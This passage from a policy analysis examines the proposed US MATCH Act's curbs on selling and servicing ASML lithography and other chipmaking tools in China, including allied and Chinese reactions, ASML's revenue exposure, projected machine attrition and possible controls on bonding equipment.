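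The Trump administration has not led this effort. It has left immersion DUV sales to Dutch licensing and has not issued a major new control on chipmaking equipment. Freifeld reported that Congress was trying to legislate because the administration had held back from updating the controls and had loosened some on advanced chips. According to 葉, a senior European official said the White House had responded to EU complaints by saying the bill was Congress's initiative alone.

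That answer may be useful to the administration. ChinaTalk compares the situation with the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974, through which Congress denied normal trade terms to the Soviet Union while the White House was seeking better relations. US negotiators could similarly tell China that Congress had left them no choice. But if the final bill leaves servicing to BIS, China would have good reason to press the administration for licences.

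### The Dutch, European, Japanese and Chinese responses

The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Rob Jetten had called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami. In early December Jetten called it "extremely unwise". Members of the Dutch parliament backed the government, and some wanted European measures to protect ASML, according to iFeng, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes.

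The European Commission took the same position. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said on 30 November, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." Neither he nor Jetten argued for unlimited Chinese access to immersion machines, which the Dutch government itself restricts. The Netherlands could keep formal control by adopting stricter rules within the 150 days, much as it did in 2023 after the understanding with Washington. That would be harder this time because the original bills call for allies to refuse nearly all sales and servicing, while Dutch officials now judge DUV applications case by case.

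Europe has resisted this kind of pressure before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the subsidiaries to continue, and Washington withdrew the order a few months later. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to cause such a break, because talks with the Netherlands and Japan have gone on for years and the bill threatens the income of a few companies, not Europe's energy supply. ASML also depends more on American technology than a pipeline does.

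Japan has less at stake in lithography but more in other tools. Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition machines and, like ASML, still services equipment in advanced Chinese plants. The company would have gained from the House substitute, which dropped the countrywide control on cryogenic etching. Nikon makes immersion machines, so the ban would apply to it directly.

China has threatened to retaliate. In April its embassy in Washington said it would safeguard its interests, according to Freifeld. After the bill moved towards the defence package in July, Beijing denounced the proposed curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). China's State Council had issued regulations on 7 April that allow countermeasures against foreign laws applied outside their own territory. IO+ reports heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If ASML stopped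 servicing a machine under contract because of the MATCH Act, it could be breaking Chinese law, and if it continued, it could be breaking American law.

### What ASML could lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026. The estimates of what the bill would cost it differ because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year | Servicing in China |
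| Up to $9 billion | All sales in China |
| 10% of expected revenue in 2028 | JPMorgan's estimate of the bill's effect |

The first two figures come from IO+ and the third from 葉. If $9 billion is 20% of ASML's sales, its total sales would be about $45 billion, so the $9 billion probably includes everything ASML sells in China. It is an upper limit on the lost revenue, because the bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories and some Chinese customers could still buy older machines that work without water. JPMorgan's 10% is a more realistic estimate, though it depends on how strict the final text is.

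Servicing accounts for only 11% to 17% of the $9 billion, so the ban on sales would cost ASML far more than the rules on servicing. The servicing rules could do more harm to Chinese factories, however, because a loss of servicing could shut down machines they already own, while a ban on sales stops them from expanding.

ASML would also lose Chinese customers that need more immersion machines per chip than anyone else because they lack EUV. According to iFeng, ASML has called the bill a bad idea that would speed up China's own toolmaking, though ASML has a financial interest in opposing it. Losing 10% of its revenue would hurt ASML but not endanger it, because it has other customers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

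### How much a ban would reduce chip output

The effect on Chinese output depends on how many machines keep working. The lithography website LithoWar puts the number of advanced ASML machines in China at about 350, and IO+ gives more than 300. The table starts with 350 machines at the beginning of 2027 and shows how many would be working five years later. The failure rates are invented. The figure of 45 new machines a year comes from China's average DUV imports from 2021 to 2024, and those imports may include some older types.

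| Case | Machines at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|
| China keeps importing 45 a year | 575 |
| Sales stop, ASML keeps servicing | 350 |
| Sales and servicing stop, 10% of machines fail each year | 207 |
| Sales and servicing stop, 30% fail each year | 59 |

A ban on sales alone would leave China with 39% fewer machines than it would otherwise have. If Chinese toolmakers delivered 20 usable machines a year, the number Aishengna planned for 2027, they would add 100 by the end of 2031 and make up 44% of the shortfall. Even machines good enough only for 28 nm chips could free ASML machines for advanced work.

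Output of advanced chips is hard to predict from the number of machines. The 350 machines also print memory and older kinds of chip, and the Chinese government could move machines from those lines to SMIC's advanced plants. A shortage might therefore affect chips for cars and appliances first and AI chips last. The sponsors want a countrywide ban because a machine sold to a 28 nm factory can end up printing 7 nm chips.

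The MATCH Act could affect memory production sooner. Epoch AI treats high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's AI chips until 2028, and its forecast assumes that CXMT will expand quickly. CXMT relies heavily on ASML equipment, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. Without new machines, it would have to convert production lines from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory. The original texts would also bar CXMT from buying the foreign tools for making TSVs, which memory stacks need too. The act might therefore reduce Huawei's output of AI chips more through CXMT than through SMIC.

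CSIS warns that disruption at CXMT and YMTC would raise prices for consumer devices and servers at a time when memory is already scarce. American AI companies buy the most memory, so restricting their Chinese competitors in this way would raise their own costs too.

### Whether the machines would stop

Supporters of a servicing ban expect it to work quickly. FDD Action thinks it could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years, and ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the tools would stop working within a year. ASML keeps full-time staff at its customers' factories to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance.

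ChinaTalk doubts that the factories would stop. Most of these engineers are Chinese and were hired in China, so they could leave ASML for a local company and keep maintaining the same machines, probably for higher pay. Replacement parts would be a bigger problem. An immersion machine needs a new laser from time to time, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply some of these lasers, and unauthorized dealers already trade in parts. ChinaTalk concludes that nobody knows how this would turn out, but that if the lithography machines did fail, advanced chipmaking in China could stop for some years.

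SMIC has been through a smaller version of this since October 2022, when American toolmakers became unable to service its advanced plants. It still developed N+3, largely on foreign machines it already had. This suggests that a factory can survive losing its suppliers' engineers. But Chinese companies know how to look after foreign etching and deposition tools because they make fairly good ones themselves, and they have much less experience with lithography. A gradual decline is therefore more likely than a sudden stop, and the 10% failure rate in the table is more plausible than the 30%.

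### The case that a ban would help China

*Lithography War*, by the pseudonymous lithography engineer @lithos_graphein (2026), argues that this decline would be worth it for China. The engineer, who runs LithoWar and claims 30 years in the field, says that if ASML left, Aishengna would get its machines, worth over $25 billion, and could then service them and study them part by part.

The argument mainly concerns the data that each machine constantly records about its own behaviour, which ASML uses to find faults and improve the next model. According to the engineer, even the factories that own the machines cannot see these data. A new toolmaker's machines normally have to run in busy factories for years before it can collect anything similar. If Aishengna took over servicing 350 working machines, it could learn how they behave in mass production without first selling any of its own.

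LithoWar also argues that selling China some immersion machines keeps Chinese-made ones out of the country's factories. It considers Nikon's immersion machines as good as ASML's, for example, but says Nikon still cannot get them into advanced plants. Chipmakers build their processes around one supplier's machines and have little reason to change. A Chinese startup would face the same barrier as long as its customers could buy from ASML. Meanwhile, chips made on immersion machines would fall further behind, so on this view the United States gains by waiting.

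The point about experience fits what happened with EUV, where ASML had to run machines in customers' factories for years before they were good enough. It also agrees with ChinaTalk on who would take over the servicing. But the argument has several weak points:

- Chinese engineers already take parts of ASML's machines apart and learn from their data. A ban would increase this access but would not create it.
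- Aishengna would need to get at the data, which ASML has presumably protected. Even with them, it would have to make the lenses, stages and lasers, and measurements do not show how to polish a lens.
- If a factory could not replace its machines, it would want to keep them running. It would probably give up only broken ones for study.
- The engineer writes that there are no shortcuts in lithography, yet expects the data to provide a very large one.

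Whether time favours the United States depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is the largest possible lead, SMIC's chips become less of a threat as TSMC moves ahead. But hundreds of new immersion machines would matter if the aim is to limit China's total computing power, even if each chip they made were several years out of date.

Forecasts for Chinese immersion machines range from 2028, the earliest date UBS gives, to about 2035 for the AI Futures Project, so a ban starting in mid-2027 would restrict China for one to eight years. If LithoWar is right, the ban itself would shorten that period. A licence requirement for servicing, as in the December compromise, avoids much of this risk as long as BIS lets ASML stay in China, but the engineer's objection to ending sales would remain.

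### Controls on bonding machines

Another option would be to restrict the equipment that joins the layers. EV Group of Austria is the main supplier of machines that bond whole wafers, the method LogicFolding uses. Tokyo Electron and the German company SUSS also make them. Besi of the Netherlands leads in machines that bond individual dies. Epoch AI lists both kinds of bonding machine as free of export controls, although machines that fill TSVs with copper need a licence.

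Neither original text of the MATCH Act names bonding machines, but both could restrict them in two ways. Officials could add them during the yearly review if China did not make enough good ones. The controls on factories could also stop SMIC and Huawei from buying them, because those controls apply to almost any foreign equipment. This second route works only for countries that make some of the equipment the bill covers. The Netherlands, Japan and Germany clearly do, but Austria's position would depend on how officials classified EV Group's products. Under the narrower House substitute, a company outside the listed groups might still be able to buy a foreign machine and bond wafers for SMIC.

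The bill's controls on TSV tools would affect LogicFolding more directly. The lower layer of the Kirin 9050 Pro has about 80,000 TSVs, and a chip with three or four layers would need TSVs in each additional layer. Freifeld, reporting on the substitute, did not say whether it kept these controls.

China is much closer to making its own bonding machines than its own advanced lithography machines. Naura unveiled a hybrid bonding machine in March 2026, and Piotech, which the House text lists, also makes them. Hwatsing, also listed, makes machines that polish and thin wafers, two steps that bonding depends on. YMTC has years of experience with hybrid bonding in storage chips. It is not publicly known whose machines bonded the Kirin 9050 Pro, so the chip is not evidence that Chinese machines are good enough for a pitch of 1.5 μm.

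A ban on bonding machines would probably hold for less time than one on lithography, mainly because bonding requires less precision. Huawei's first chip requires the two wafers to line up within 0.5 μm, a third of the distance between pads. If that ratio stayed the same, Huawei's later target of 480 nm between pads would require an accuracy of 160 nm. That is about 100 times looser than the 1.5 nm overlay of the immersion machines the Dutch began to control in 2023. But a Chinese toolmaker would also have to match the speed and cleanliness of EV Group's machines, and a single dust particle can keep many pads from joining.

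A ban on bonding machines would also limit Huawei's total computing power less than a cut in immersion machines would. SMIC could still make single-layer chips, including all the Ascend chips on Huawei's roadmap before 2030, and would get more of them than stacked chips from the same number of wafers. Having fewer immersion machines would reduce the supply of both kinds of chip.
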